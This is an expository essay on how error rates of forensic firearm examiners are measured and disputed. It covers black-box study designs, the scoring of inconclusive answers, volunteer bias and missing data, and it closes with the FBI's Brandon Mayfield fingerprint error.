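In the largest of these tests, Hamby and colleagues gave each of 440 examiners 15 questioned bullets, along with two test fires from each of ten Ruger barrels. The factory had cut the rifling (the spiral grooves that make a bullet spin) in the ten barrels one after another, so the marks they left on bullets should have been easy to confuse. The examiners still gave 6,593 correct answers and called the other seven comparisons inconclusive.

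Every questioned bullet came from one of the ten barrels. In a closed-set test like this, an examiner can get a perfect score by picking whichever test fire looks most similar. In an open-set test, as in casework, the right gun may be missing, so the examiner also has to decide whether the most similar test fire is similar enough to call a match. An examiner who always picked the most similar test fire would make a false match every time the right gun was missing.

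Examiners can work out that a set is closed without being told. One of the closed-set studies acknowledged that participants could have assumed it from the answer sheet. They would have grown surer as one questioned item after another resembled a test fire.

PCAST pooled four closed-set studies. Of 10,230 answers, 10,205 were correct, 23 were inconclusive and two were wrong. That is one error in about 5,100 definite answers.

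Other studies gave examiners one set of bullets or cartridge cases and asked which ones came from the same gun. Researchers like this design because a few objects yield many comparisons. A set of n objects contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten bullets make 45. But the answers depend on one another. Once an examiner has matched bullet A with bullet B, bullet C must match both or neither. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a military laboratory, compared this to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the first answers help fill in the rest.

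A count of zero errors can also be misleading when examiners rarely reach a definite conclusion. In a 2005 FBI study of this type, examiners made no false matches in 704 comparisons of items from different guns, but they called 97 percent of those comparisons inconclusive, which left only 18 definite conclusions. By PCAST's formula, 18 correct answers out of 18 are compatible with an error rate as high as 15 percent.

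Firearm examiners did not accept this criticism. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee, the field's standards committee, reviewed PCAST's analysis in its *Response to the PCAST Call for Additional References* and disagreed with the findings. The older studies do have some value, since examiners could hardly have sorted bullets from ten consecutively made barrels so well if the marks carried no information. PCAST itself accepted that examiners can link ammunition to a gun under some circumstances. But a closed-set study cannot measure how often examiners will link ammunition to the wrong gun.

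### Tests in which the gun may be missing

The Miami-Dade police laboratory came closer to measuring that. It gave 165 examiners 15 questioned samples each, fired from ten pistols, along with test fires from all but one of the pistols. Two of the 15 samples came from that pistol, so the correct answer for both was that no test fire matched. On those two samples, the examiners gave 188 eliminations, 138 inconclusive answers and 4 false matches.

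The first Ames Laboratory study, which PCAST considered the only properly designed one, was fully open. The researchers bought 25 new Ruger pistols and gave each of 218 examiners 15 separate problems. Each problem consisted of one questioned cartridge case and three test fires from a single pistol. The questioned case came from that pistol in five problems and from a different one in ten. The 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns produced 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false matches.

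PCAST calculated the false positive rates from definite conclusions only:

- Miami-Dade: 4 / (188 + 4) = 2.1 percent, or 1 in 48
- Ames: 22 / (1,421 + 22) = 1.5 percent, or 1 in 66

The upper bound for the Ames study is 2.2 percent, or 1 in 46. For Miami-Dade, PCAST gives 1 in 19 in its text and 1 in 21 in its summary table. The 1 in 19 figure appears to be the upper end of a two-sided interval, and 1 in 21 is the one-sided bound that PCAST normally used.

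Both estimates are more than 75 times the closed-set figure. Inconclusive answers rose even more sharply, from 0.2 percent to 42 percent in the Miami-Dade test and 34 percent in the Ames test. Some of the change may be due to differences in the guns, since the Miami-Dade test used Glock barrels, which tend to mark bullets poorly. But the Ames test used ordinary Rugers, and its false positive rate was still far above the closed-set rate.

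Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches in the Ames study, so PCAST's bound, which assumes independent trials, is probably too low. If a few people make most of the errors, the error rate depends mainly on how common such people are, and a test of 218 examiners provides much less information about that than 1,443 independent comparisons would.

### The second Ames study

Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) described a larger test in the preprint *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*. The FBI paid the Ames Laboratory to help run it. One criticism of the first study was that its pistols were not made consecutively. To make the task hard this time, the researchers used mostly consecutively made barrels and slides, chose pistols likely to share subclass characteristics, and used steel ammunition, which takes marks less well than brass.

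Each packet contained 15 problems with bullets and 15 with cartridge cases, and about a third of the problems were true matches. The share varied between packets so examiners could not work out how many matches to expect. One team wrote to the examiners without knowing the answers, while another scored the results without knowing who the examiners were. In the first round, which measured accuracy, 173 examiners completed 8,640 comparisons.

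The published version, by Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, gives the raw counts, so the results can be set beside the two earlier studies by PCAST's method. This table covers only comparisons of items from different guns:

| Study | Eliminations | Inconclusive | False matches | False positive rate, definite conclusions | Upper bound |
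|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade | 188 | 138 | 4 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| First Ames | 1,421 | 735 | 22 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Second Ames, cartridge cases | 1,375 | 1,434 | 26 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 39 |
| Second Ames, bullets | 961 | 1,861 | 20 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 34 |

Monson and colleagues reported lower rates, 0.933 percent for cartridge cases and 0.656 percent for bullets, because they included inconclusive answers in the total. Whether to include them is disputed, and the choice has a large effect here because examiners called about half of the cartridge-case comparisons and two-thirds of the bullet comparisons inconclusive when the items came from different guns.

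When two items came from the same gun, examiners declared a match about three times in four. They wrongly concluded that the items came from different guns in an estimated 1.87 percent of these comparisons for cartridge cases and 2.87 percent for bullets.

A minority of examiners again made the errors. Ten of the 173 made all 20 false bullet matches, and one of the ten declared a match in 4 of 18 comparisons of bullets from different guns. The researchers therefore did not assume that every examiner had the same error rate. They used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner a personal error probability drawn from a distribution that can be symmetric or skewed, and estimated the average of those probabilities. For false matches between bullets, the 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.305 to 1.42 percent. The average is the expected rate for an examiner picked at random,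 and a particular expert witness may be much better or much worse.

Monson and colleagues found no correlation between examiners' errors and either their experience or their type of training, although the profession has long cited both in court.

The researchers suggested that their error rates may be an upper bound for real casework, since casework evidence is generally easier to compare than their specimens. Participants also worked without the second examiner who would normally check a match. Several complained that they could not examine the pistol itself, and one said that a cast of the barrel would quickly have shown whether a mark was a subclass characteristic.

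Those are good reasons to expect fewer errors in casework, but there are also reasons to expect more. The bullets had been fired into a laboratory trap, not into a wall or a person, and the examiners knew they were being tested. Of the 256 examiners who first expressed interest, only 173 took part. If less careful examiners were more likely to drop out, the measured error rate is too low.

An earlier study shows how much dropouts can matter. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes an open-set test in which 18 examiners received 20 problems each. One examiner withdrew after making five false matches. The other 17 made one false match between them, and the results cover only their answers.

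Small tests can also miss error-prone examiners. Several open-set tests with eight to eleven examiners recorded no false matches. But if about 6 percent of examiners make nearly all the errors, as with the bullets in the second Ames study, a random group of ten will include none of them more than half the time.

### Do examiners agree with each other?

Foundational validity also requires repeatable and reproducible results, so the researchers in the second Ames study sent out some of the packets again. In one round, 105 examiners unknowingly received 5,700 comparisons they had already done. In another, examiners received 5,790 comparisons that someone else had done.

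*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) points out that consistency is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since examiners can agree with each other and all be wrong. But if two examiners reach different conclusions about the same pair of bullets, at least one of them has not given the right answer.

In the test with the dropout, all 17 remaining examiners agreed on four of the seven problems with a true match. They did not all agree on any of the 13 problems in which the guns were different, mostly because they chose different grades of inconclusive.

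The most detailed evidence on disagreement comes from the Bullet Black Box Study, which NIST ran with Noblis, a non-profit research company. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,156 comparisons by 49 practising examiners, using bullets from several makes of pistol. Some comparisons included test fires from a known gun, and others had only two questioned bullets, as when police find bullets at two crime scenes but no gun. According to the paper, no earlier study had measured how accurately examiners compare damaged bullets or pairs of questioned bullets, or whether hollow-point bullets give different results from fully jacketed ones.

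A working group of 17 people, mostly firearm examiners, then considered what laboratories should do about the results. According to the Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), examiners directly contradicted each other less than 1 percent of the time, with one declaring a match and another an elimination. Almost all the other disagreements were between a definite conclusion and an inconclusive one.

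The working group says that calling either examiner wrong in that situation would oversimplify, because they disagree only about whether the marks are sufficient. But the difference can matter a great deal to a defendant, since one examiner would tell the jury that the defendant's gun fired the bullet and the other would say that the evidence is inconclusive.

No second examiner repeated a false match. The working group takes this as evidence that a blind check, by someone who does not know the first examiner's answer, would generally catch such errors. The evidence is thin, since each problem went to an average of only 2.3 people, and some went to just one. Only 12 percent of participants said their laboratory always required a blind check, and 61 percent said theirs required verification of any kind only for some decisions.

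### Damaged bullets and smoother barrels

The more damaged a bullet was, the more often examiners called the comparison inconclusive. The type of rifling also mattered. Most barrels have square-edged grooves separated by raised strips called lands, but the older Glock 17 pistols in the study had polygonal rifling, which has a rounded profile. Examiners far more often called comparisons of bullets from these pistols inconclusive or judged the bullets unsuitable for comparison.

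All the false matches involved bullets of the same calibre, with the same number and width of lands and grooves. One would expect this if examiners can reliably spot different class characteristics and make mistakes only on the fine detail. Almost all the false eliminations happened when examiners compared two questioned bullets from the same gun that looked different because one had a full metal jacket and the other a hollow point.

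Hicklin and colleagues recommend against summarizing their study with an overall rate, because such a rate depends on the mix of guns and bullets the researchers chose. Suppose examiners call 20 percent of comparisons inconclusive for one pistol and 80 percent for another. With no change in the examiners' performance on either pistol, the overall rate would be 26 percent if nine-tenths of the comparisons involved the first pistol and 74 percent if nine-tenths involved the second.

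Performance also varied among the examiners. Two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false matches. Most of those who made no errors gave fewer correct definite answers than average and more inconclusive ones, so a laboratory that judged its staff only on errors would reward inconclusive answers. Eighteen examiners never eliminated a gun when the bullets came from the same model of pistol, even though their laboratories allowed it.

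The Bullet Black Box Working Group also re-examined the problems with the most errors and often could not tell how an examiner had reached a decision. Its members suspected that some participants did not understand how much agreement is enough for an identification when a bullet has few scratches. This is a serious admission from a group that included AFTE's president, because AFTE's theory leaves that judgment to the examiner's training and experience.

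Its 14 recommendations were unanimous. A second examiner should check every conclusion, including inconclusive ones, and at least some of the checks should be blind. Examiners should not choose their own checkers, and they should photograph the marks they relied on. Laboratories should record how often the two examiners disagree and look for staff with unusual patterns of decisions. In court, examiners should not suggest that their colleagues would always reach the same conclusion.

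### Are there now two sound studies?

In 2016 PCAST withheld its approval of firearm comparison for lack of a second sound study by a separate group.

By number alone, the field now has enough studies. The second Ames study was open, and it was larger and harder than the first but found a similar false positive rate. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, another large study, tested 228 examiners from laboratories across the United States and concluded that the technique is valid and that definite conclusions are rarely wrong. All the rates in the table above are below PCAST's 5 percent ceiling for a reliable method.

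A sceptic can reply that the two Ames studies are not really independent. The same laboratory ran both, with some of the same researchers. The FBI funded the second, FBI staff fired the ammunition, and the published accuracy paper has three authors, all of whom worked for the FBI Laboratory. PCAST had asked for third parties with no stake in the outcome. Even the study of 228 examiners has a link to Ames, since Iowa State University, which runs the Ames Laboratory, approved its protocol.

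*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) disputes that a study following PCAST's advice can supply an error rate for a whole discipline. Volunteers are not a random sample of examiners, and the test items are not a random sample of evidence. Results also vary between studies. In a 2020 open-set test of bullets from consecutively made Beretta barrels, the false positive rate was 0.08 percent, about an eighth of the rate for bullets in the second Ames study. PCAST wrote in its addendum that a study establishes a method's validity only within the bounds set by its test problems.

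For cartridge cases from ordinary pistols, the optimists seem to have the better argument. PCAST approved fingerprint comparison based on two studies by police laboratories, so it would be inconsistent to hold firearm examiners to a stricter rule about independence. A court could reasonably treat the method as tested, with a false positive rate of very roughly 1 in 50 definite conclusions, if inconclusive answers do not count as errors.

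The evidence for firearm comparison is weaker for bullets, and weakest for damaged bullets and bullets fired from polygonal barrels. The Bullet Black Box Study was the first to test damaged bullets, and its working group calls it exploratory and too small to give precise rates.

An error rate of 1 in 50 is also much higher than "rarely if ever" suggests. An examiner who gives the jury the Ames figures is making a much more modest claim than the profession used to make.

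### Comparing bullets by computer

PCAST thought it was more important to replace examiners' judgment with an objective method than to keep testing that judgment. In 2016 it expected fully automated comparison to be possible soon, and said the main obstacle was a lack of large databases. In a 2010 study of toolmarks, however, people had outperformed a computer program.

Rethwisch and Hofmann (2025), in *Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons*, describe a current method. A microscope makes a three-dimensional scan of each area of the bullet that a land has scratched. The software takes a slice across the scratches to get a line of peaks and valleys, then subtracts the bullet's natural curve. It slides the line from one bullet along the line from another until they fit best, and records their correlation.

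A barrel with six lands leaves six scratched areas on a bullet, so comparing each area on one bullet with each area on another gives 36 correlations. If the same barrel fired both bullets, six of the correlations should be high, because each land scratched both bullets, and the other 30 should be low. The overall score is the average of the six minus the average of the 30. If those averages were 0.8 and 0.3, the score would be 0.5. Subtracting the second average prevents two bullets from scoring well just because all their scratches look vaguely alike.

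Rethwisch and Hofmann applied this to a reference set made with Houston's crime laboratory, which contained 40 bullets from each of 13 Ruger barrels. Ten of the barrels, labelled A to J, had been made consecutively. In the results, bullets 35 to 40 from barrel D resembled one another but not the barrel's other bullets.

To check whether someone had scanned the grooves instead of the lands, the researchers scanned the grooves of two of the bullets, and the scores got worse. When they rescanned the lands, the two bullets fitted in with the rest of barrel D, so the original scans were at fault. They then compared one of the original scans with a good bullet from each of the other 12 barrels. The bullet from barrel C was an excellent match, and the other 11 scored poorly. The six scans also fitted well among barrel C's. Somebody had probably scanned bullets from barrel C and filed them under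 D.

Every test in this field depends on correct labels. If researchers had used those six scans to test examiners, any examiner who correctly said that the scans did not come from barrel D would have been marked wrong. In a study with only 20 or 30 false matches, a few bad labels could noticeably raise or lower the error rate.

However, researchers who relabel a bullet whenever it gets a surprising score may remove the algorithm's mistakes from the test. In this case the new scans supported the correction, although the same algorithm scored them.

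The method also still requires human judgment, since someone must decide which scans are too poor to use and how high a score must be to count as a match. These barrels mark bullets so well that the scratches are almost visible to the naked eye, so we can infer little from the results about how well the software would work on a flattened bullet from an old Glock.

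## The dispute over how to count errors in firearm studies

A false positive rate of about 1 in 50 leaves out every comparison that examiners called inconclusive. In the first Ames study, the 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns ended in 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false matches. Those counts yield three very different error rates:

- Inconclusive answers count as correct: 22 / 2,178 = 1.0 percent
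- Inconclusive answers are left out: 22 / 1,443 = 1.5 percent
- Inconclusive answers count as errors: (22 + 735) / 2,178 = 34.8 percent

### Three ways to score an inconclusive answer

The Ames researchers reported the 1.0 percent. The statisticians Dorfman and Valliant write in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (2022) that almost all firearm studies calculate error rates the same way. The argument for this method is that AFTE's scale allows "inconclusive" as a proper answer, and an examiner who gives that answer has not said anything false. Sometimes no other answer is justified. Scurich and John cite a test with a Ruger pistol whose breech face and firing pin were so smooth that they left few or no reproducible marks. A match would have been the correct answer, but an examiner who declared one from those marks would have been guessing.

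PCAST left inconclusive answers out of the false-match rate so that a large number of them could not lower it. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance on medical tests, calls it inappropriate to discard unclear results. They add that both conventions reward an examiner for answering "inconclusive" to the hardest problems.

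The legal scholar Jonathan Koehler argued in 2007 for treating inconclusive answers as errors. The two cartridge cases came from different guns, and the examination failed to establish that. The statistician Heike Hofmann and colleagues call the result a "process error" rate, to distinguish it from mistakes by the examiner. An innocent gun owner has a 34.8 percent chance of not being cleared by the examination. But it would be misleading to call this a false positive rate, since examiners did not declare a match in 735 of the 757 comparisons counted as errors.

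So each rate correctly answers some question, and the harm comes from quoting it in answer to a different one. A juror learns little from the 1.0 percent rate alone about how far to trust a declared match. *Surveying Practicing Firearm Examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) reports that examiners estimated the false positive rate across their field at 1 percent, but that very few could name a study that supported the estimate.

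Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed counting some inconclusive answers as errors and others as correct. "Inconclusive" would be an error if the marks were good enough to show whether two items shared a source, and any other answer would be an error if the marks were too poor. A panel of experts, or a majority of the examiners in the study, would decide which marks were good enough. But the panel can be wrong, and a correct elimination would then count as a mistake. Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou also object in principle that two items either share a source or do not, so "inconclusive" cannot be a third kind of truth. Scurich and John reply that the condition of the evidence is a fact too. That seems right, but the condition of the marks has to be measured separately, and a vote among examiners is a poor way to measure it.

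Dorfman and Valliant describe a better measurement, though so far only as an ideal. Software would score the similarity of many pairs from the same gun and many from different guns. For a new pair, it would then calculate how much more often that score occurs in one group than in the other. If the ratio was below a set limit (they suggest 8), whichever group had the higher frequency, "inconclusive" would be the right answer.

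Until such software exists, Cuellar and colleagues recommend the FDA's procedure of calculating the error rate twice, first counting every inconclusive answer as a match and then counting every one as an elimination. For cartridge cases in the second Ames study, this gives false positive rates of 51.4 percent and 0.92 percent.

The upper figure is an unlikely worst case. It is correct only if examiners would have declared a match even where they had noted that the marks disagreed. Of the 1,434 inconclusive answers about cartridge cases from different guns, 620 leaned toward elimination and only 177 leaned toward a match. If examiners had declared a match in all 177, the false positive rate would have been 203 / 2,835, or 7.2 percent, which is far below 51 percent but almost eight times the published rate.

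### When examiners answer differently in tests

An inconclusive answer in a study has little effect on the estimated error rate if the examiner would have given the same answer in a real case. But examiners may be more cautious in tests. If they would have reached a definite conclusion in casework for 300 of the 735 inconclusive comparisons, and one in ten of those conclusions would have been a false match, the false positive rate among definite conclusions would be (22 + 30) / (1,443 + 300), or 3.0 percent, about twice the rate in the study. Dorfman and Valliant call inconclusive answers "potential errors" because they can hide mistakes that examiners would make in casework.

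Some evidence suggests that examiners give more inconclusive answers in tests than in casework. Undark (2026) reported that examiners in Houston appeared to give more of them when they recognized a test. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) cites research that found inconclusive answers to be far more common in studies than in casework. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because examiners mostly give inconclusive answers when the guns are different. If police usually send in the right gun, casework will produce fewer inconclusive answers even if examiners behave the same way in both settings.

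Expectations can also push examiners toward matches. In 2012 Knapp and Garvin reported a small open-set test, then an unusual design. The examiners made 430 comparisons and 22 clear errors, an overall error rate of 5.1 percent. But 21 of those errors were false matches, and the examiners made only 32 correct eliminations, so when the guns were different, about 40 percent of their definite conclusions were wrong. The firearm examiner Ronald Nichols blamed the test, saying that many participants had assumed every bullet had a match. If he is right, examiners' answers depend partly on what they believe about the test, and the error rate from a test they know they are taking may not apply to casework.

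### What an inconclusive answer is worth as evidence

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), by Guyll, Madon and colleagues, treats inconclusive answers as neither correct nor incorrect and asks what a court can learn from them. The researchers gave each of 228 examiners eight comparisons, using Beretta and HiPoint pistols that had been in circulation in Iowa. The examiners gave these answers:

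| True source | Match | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 | 900 |

Only six of the 1,429 definite conclusions were wrong. Of the 382 inconclusive answers, 323, or 85 percent, concerned cartridge cases from different guns. That figure alone does not justify telling a jury that an inconclusive result means an 85 percent chance that the suspect's gun is the wrong one.

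That would be a mistake, because the 85 percent depends on the researchers' decision to make about half of the pairs different-source. Examiners called 35.9 percent of the different-source pairs inconclusive and 6.5 percent of the same-source pairs. Suppose police send in 1,000 pairs, 900 of them same-source. At those rates, examiners would call about 59 same-source pairs and 36 different-source pairs inconclusive, so only 38 percent of the inconclusive answers would concern different guns. If 900 of the pairs were different-source instead, the figure would be 98 percent.

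A likelihood ratio avoids this problem by comparing the two rates directly. Here it is 35.9 / 6.5, or about 5.5, so an inconclusive answer multiplies the odds that the guns are different by about 5.5, whatever the starting odds. Starting from even odds again gives 85 percent, and a juror who starts from other odds will get a different probability.

For a declared match, the likelihood ratio is the Bayes factor from the earlier examples. Here it is 93.4 percent divided by 0.6 percent, or about 170, with inconclusive answers included in both totals. This is the best argument for the Ames researchers' way of counting, but the argument holds only if people also report the sensitivity counted the same way.

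The ratio of 5.5 still depends on the guns and on the examiners. Guyll and colleagues put it at 3.2 for the Berettas and 55.8 for the HiPoints, whose marks are easier to compare. The HiPoint ratio is very uncertain because it rests on only three inconclusive answers about same-source pairs.

Eighteen percent of the examiners never eliminated a gun. They called every different-source pair inconclusive unless they wrongly declared a match, and they never called a same-source pair inconclusive, so their "inconclusive" was in effect an elimination. AFTE's guidance advises caution about eliminating a gun on fine detail alone, since wear or damage can change its marks, and many laboratories forbid such eliminations. A juror who hears "inconclusive" will probably take it to mean that the test found nothing, and an innocent defendant loses useful evidence. Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to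 disclose these results to the defence, which seems the minimum prosecutors should do.

### Volunteers, guns and missing answers

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 firearm studies and concluded that every one had flaws that made it invalid. Both sides of the dispute have a stake in the outcome. Michael Rosenblum, one of the paper's four authors, has worked as an expert witness for the defence, and the paper reuses material from his testimony. FBI staff wrote the main paper on the second Ames study.

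Their first complaint is about which examiners, guns and ammunition the researchers tested. The FBI's researchers said they designed their study to give a "representative estimate" of how examiners who testify perform. But *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* found evidence that the volunteers in a popular firearm study may make fewer errors than examiners in general. No study in the review reported using damaged or corroded guns, although criminals use such guns, and nobody had first worked out which guns and ammunition turn up in crimes in order to sample from them. Guyll and colleagues partly met this objection by using pistols that had already been in circulation, but they used only two models.

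Missing answers are a separate problem. More than 30 percent of the data in the second Ames study is missing because examiners dropped out or left problems unanswered. To see how this can hide errors, suppose ten examiners each receive 20 pairs from different guns. Eight are careful, return all their answers and make one false match in total. The other two would each make four false matches if they finished, but each returns only the five easiest problems, all answered correctly.

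- Answers returned: 8 × 20 + 2 × 5 = 170, with 1 false match, or 0.6 percent
- Answers if everyone had finished: 200, with 9 false matches, or 4.5 percent

The published rate would be less than a seventh of the true rate, and no one could tell from the returned answers. The missing answers would bias the rate much less if people had dropped out only because they were busy. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* found that ignoring missing answers in a recent fingerprint study likely made the error rates too low. Statistical methods can correct for some of this bias if researchers know enough about the people who did not answer.

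The FBI researchers' confidence intervals allowed for differences between examiners but not for differences between guns, which were large. Examiners eliminated the gun in 26 to 86 percent of different-source comparisons, depending on which of 27 Berettas of the same model had fired the cartridge cases. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that including this variation raises the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for false matches with cartridge cases from the published 1.57 percent to at least 18 percent.

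The limit can be so high because the study used few guns. In an extreme case, some pairs of guns would leave marks so similar that every examiner would be fooled. The study used 37 guns for cartridge cases, which make only 18 pairs with no gun in common. If 18 percent of all pairs were deceptive, a random set of 18 would still contain none of them about 3 percent of the time (0.82^18). Adding examiners would not help, because they would all be looking at the same guns.

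An error rate near 18 percent is possible on this argument, but unlikely. The first Ames study and the study by Guyll and colleagues used other pistols and also found few false matches, which would be surprising if deceptive pairs were common. Cuellar and colleagues reply that combining studies can't fix flaws they all share. That is true of the use of volunteers and the missing answers, which could bias every study in the same direction. The objection is weaker for the choice of guns, because testing a new set of guns could reveal deceptive pairs that earlier studies missed.

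### False eliminations

In 1995 a Texas jury convicted Nanon Williams of murdering Adonius Collier in a Houston park. Williams and another man, Vaal Guevara, had met Collier there. A police firearms examiner testified that the bullet from Collier's body was .25 calibre, like Williams's gun, and that there was "no way in the world" Guevara's .22 calibre pistol had fired it. Later testing showed that Guevara's pistol had fired it.

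The examiner's false elimination counted against Williams. If investigators believe one of a few known guns fired a bullet, ruling out the one that did throws suspicion on the others. Calibre is also a class characteristic, which people expect an expert to get right. This bullet was deformed, and the examiner had stated its calibre without first putting it under a microscope.

Studies of firearm comparison have paid much less attention to false eliminations than to false identifications. The false negative rate is the share of same-source comparisons that end in a wrong elimination. Cuellar found that only 45 percent of the 28 studies reported both this rate and the false positive rate. PCAST's summary table of firearm studies covers only comparisons between different guns. Yet false eliminations were the more common mistake in the second Ames study. For bullets, with inconclusive answers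 left out, the false negative rate was 3.7 percent and the false positive rate was 2.0 percent.

Cuellar wants researchers to test eliminations based on class characteristics, even though many people regard them as common sense. She has some evidence that examiners disagree about what the class characteristics are. On one test item that should have been an easy elimination based on class, 29 of 67 participants failed to eliminate. In a commercial proficiency test, 80 examiners attributed their eliminations to differences in class characteristics, while 56 said that the class characteristics agreed and only the fine detail differed.

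### Replies from examiners, and the Texas commission

Some defenders of the field deny that a study's error rate can be attributed to the discipline. *Report of Findings RISCL*, a document on the University of Rhode Island's website, argues that such rates reflect failures by individual examiners. The studies do show that a minority of examiners make most of the errors. But a jury seldom knows whether the witness is in that minority, and without the witness's own record, the average error rate is the best available guide to how likely the witness is to be wrong.

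The Department of Justice rejected PCAST's claim that only appropriately designed black-box studies can establish error rates. In a declaration for the prosecution in a Washington case, Biedermann, Bruce Budowle and Christophe Champod took a milder position. They wanted researchers to report inconclusive answers as a separate statistic, counted as neither right nor wrong. Their proposal is sensible, and critics of the studies could accept it without giving up their other objections.

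The complaint that lawyers filed for Williams led to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* (2024). The commission accredits the state's crime laboratories, and its members are seven scientists or doctors and two lawyers. It concluded that error rates from black-box studies are not a suitable measure of how well firearm comparison works, and that examiners should not cite them as a measure of accuracy in a particular case.

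The commission's first main reason was that examiners can choose among five answers, three of them grades of inconclusive, so false positive and false negative rates leave out too much. A method that always ends in "inconclusive" has the same zero error rates as a method that is always right. The second was that laboratories follow different procedures, for example on when to allow an elimination, so a national study may not describe the method that produced the result in court.

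The commission wants each laboratory to publish two tables from its own data. One, like the table of Guyll and colleagues' results above, would show how often its examiners declared a match, an elimination or an inconclusive result for same-source and different-source pairs. The other would show how often two examiners reached the same conclusion about the same evidence.

The first reason is a good argument for publishing the whole table, but not for keeping the error rates from a jury, since anyone can calculate them from the table. The second reason is stronger, though a single laboratory will take a long time to collect enough data. The commission illustrated its proposal with a commercial proficiency test that included three bullets from a different gun of the same brand as the suspect's. Across all participants, 19 percent of the answers about these bullets were false matches. The 18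 Texas participants made no false matches, but two-thirds of their answers were inconclusive, which leaves about 18 definite conclusions. That record is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 15 percent, by PCAST's formula.

The commission had delayed its report, hoping to see NIST's review of the field, which began in 2019. As of May 2026, NIST's page for *Firearm Examination* still listed even the draft as unreleased.

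### What a better study could settle

A better study could answer most of the criticisms about design. Researchers could draw guns at random from those that police have seized, including worn and damaged ones, and calculate in advance how many they need. Laboratories could assign examiners to take part, which would reduce volunteer bias and dropouts. Medical researchers already use statistical methods for studies in which many people judge the same items, such as when several doctors read the same scans. A study with enough same-source pairs, including damaged bullets and different kinds of ammunition, would also measure false eliminations properly.

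To learn whether examiners answer "inconclusive" more often because they know they are being tested, laboratories have to slip test items into ordinary casework. A larger declared test would not show this. No study can show which of the three rates from the first Ames study is the right one, because all three come from the same counts and measure different things.

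## Experiments on contextual bias and the Brandon Mayfield case

In most black-box studies, examiners receive little besides the items to compare. In casework, they may also know that the suspect has confessed or that a colleague has already declared a match. Contextual bias occurs when case information that the comparison does not require influences an examiner's judgment. Such information contributed less than many assume to the FBI's 2004 fingerprint error in the Brandon Mayfield case, which people often cite as the classic example of this bias.

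### The print on the blue bag

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a blue plastic bag of detonators. The bag had two usable fingerprints on it, and police sent images of these and 12 other prints to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

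Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag so that a computer could search for similar ones. The FBI's databases covered more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 candidates, and Green had to decide whether any of them matched. According to the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, he chose the candidate ranked fourth in the search of criminal arrest records. He did not yet know that this was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had been arrested as a teenager in 1985 on a car burglary charge that did not lead to a conviction.

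The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, assigned the verification to John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew that Green had already declared a match. Massey agreed on March 19. Wieners also concurred without doing a full examination, although the upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger and gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and also noticed differences. One decided the comparison was too difficult to finish in the time he had, and the other thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

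The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was Muslim, that his wife was born in Egypt, and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI Laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, without having asked why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners met the Spanish examiners in Madrid on April 21. The examiners had found eight points of similarity, but also differences in the upper left and at the bottom of the print. Wieners attributed the differences to pressure or a second touch, and the Spanish agreed to look again.

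In early May, reporters began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence. It arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, someone a court can detain because his testimony matters to a criminal case. The court appointed an independent expert, Kenneth Moses, who concluded on May 19 that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went home on May 20 after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

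### How ten similarities became fifteen

Once the Spanish police had found the man who left the print on the bag, the Inspector General could compare the print with both his fingerprints and Mayfield's. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* reports that comparison, made with three outside fingerprint examiners as consultants.

Green had charted 15 points at which he thought the ridges in both prints ended, split or formed a dot. Ten of these points corresponded to real features on Daoud's finger, and Mayfield's finger happened to have nearly the same arrangement of features. Such a close resemblance is extremely unusual. Published examples of similar prints from different people had shown no more than eight or nine such features in agreement.

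The database search made such a coincidence more likely, because it picks out the most similar prints on file, and Daoud's were not on file. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a professional board that investigated complaints of wrong identifications, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications. All but one came from computer searches.

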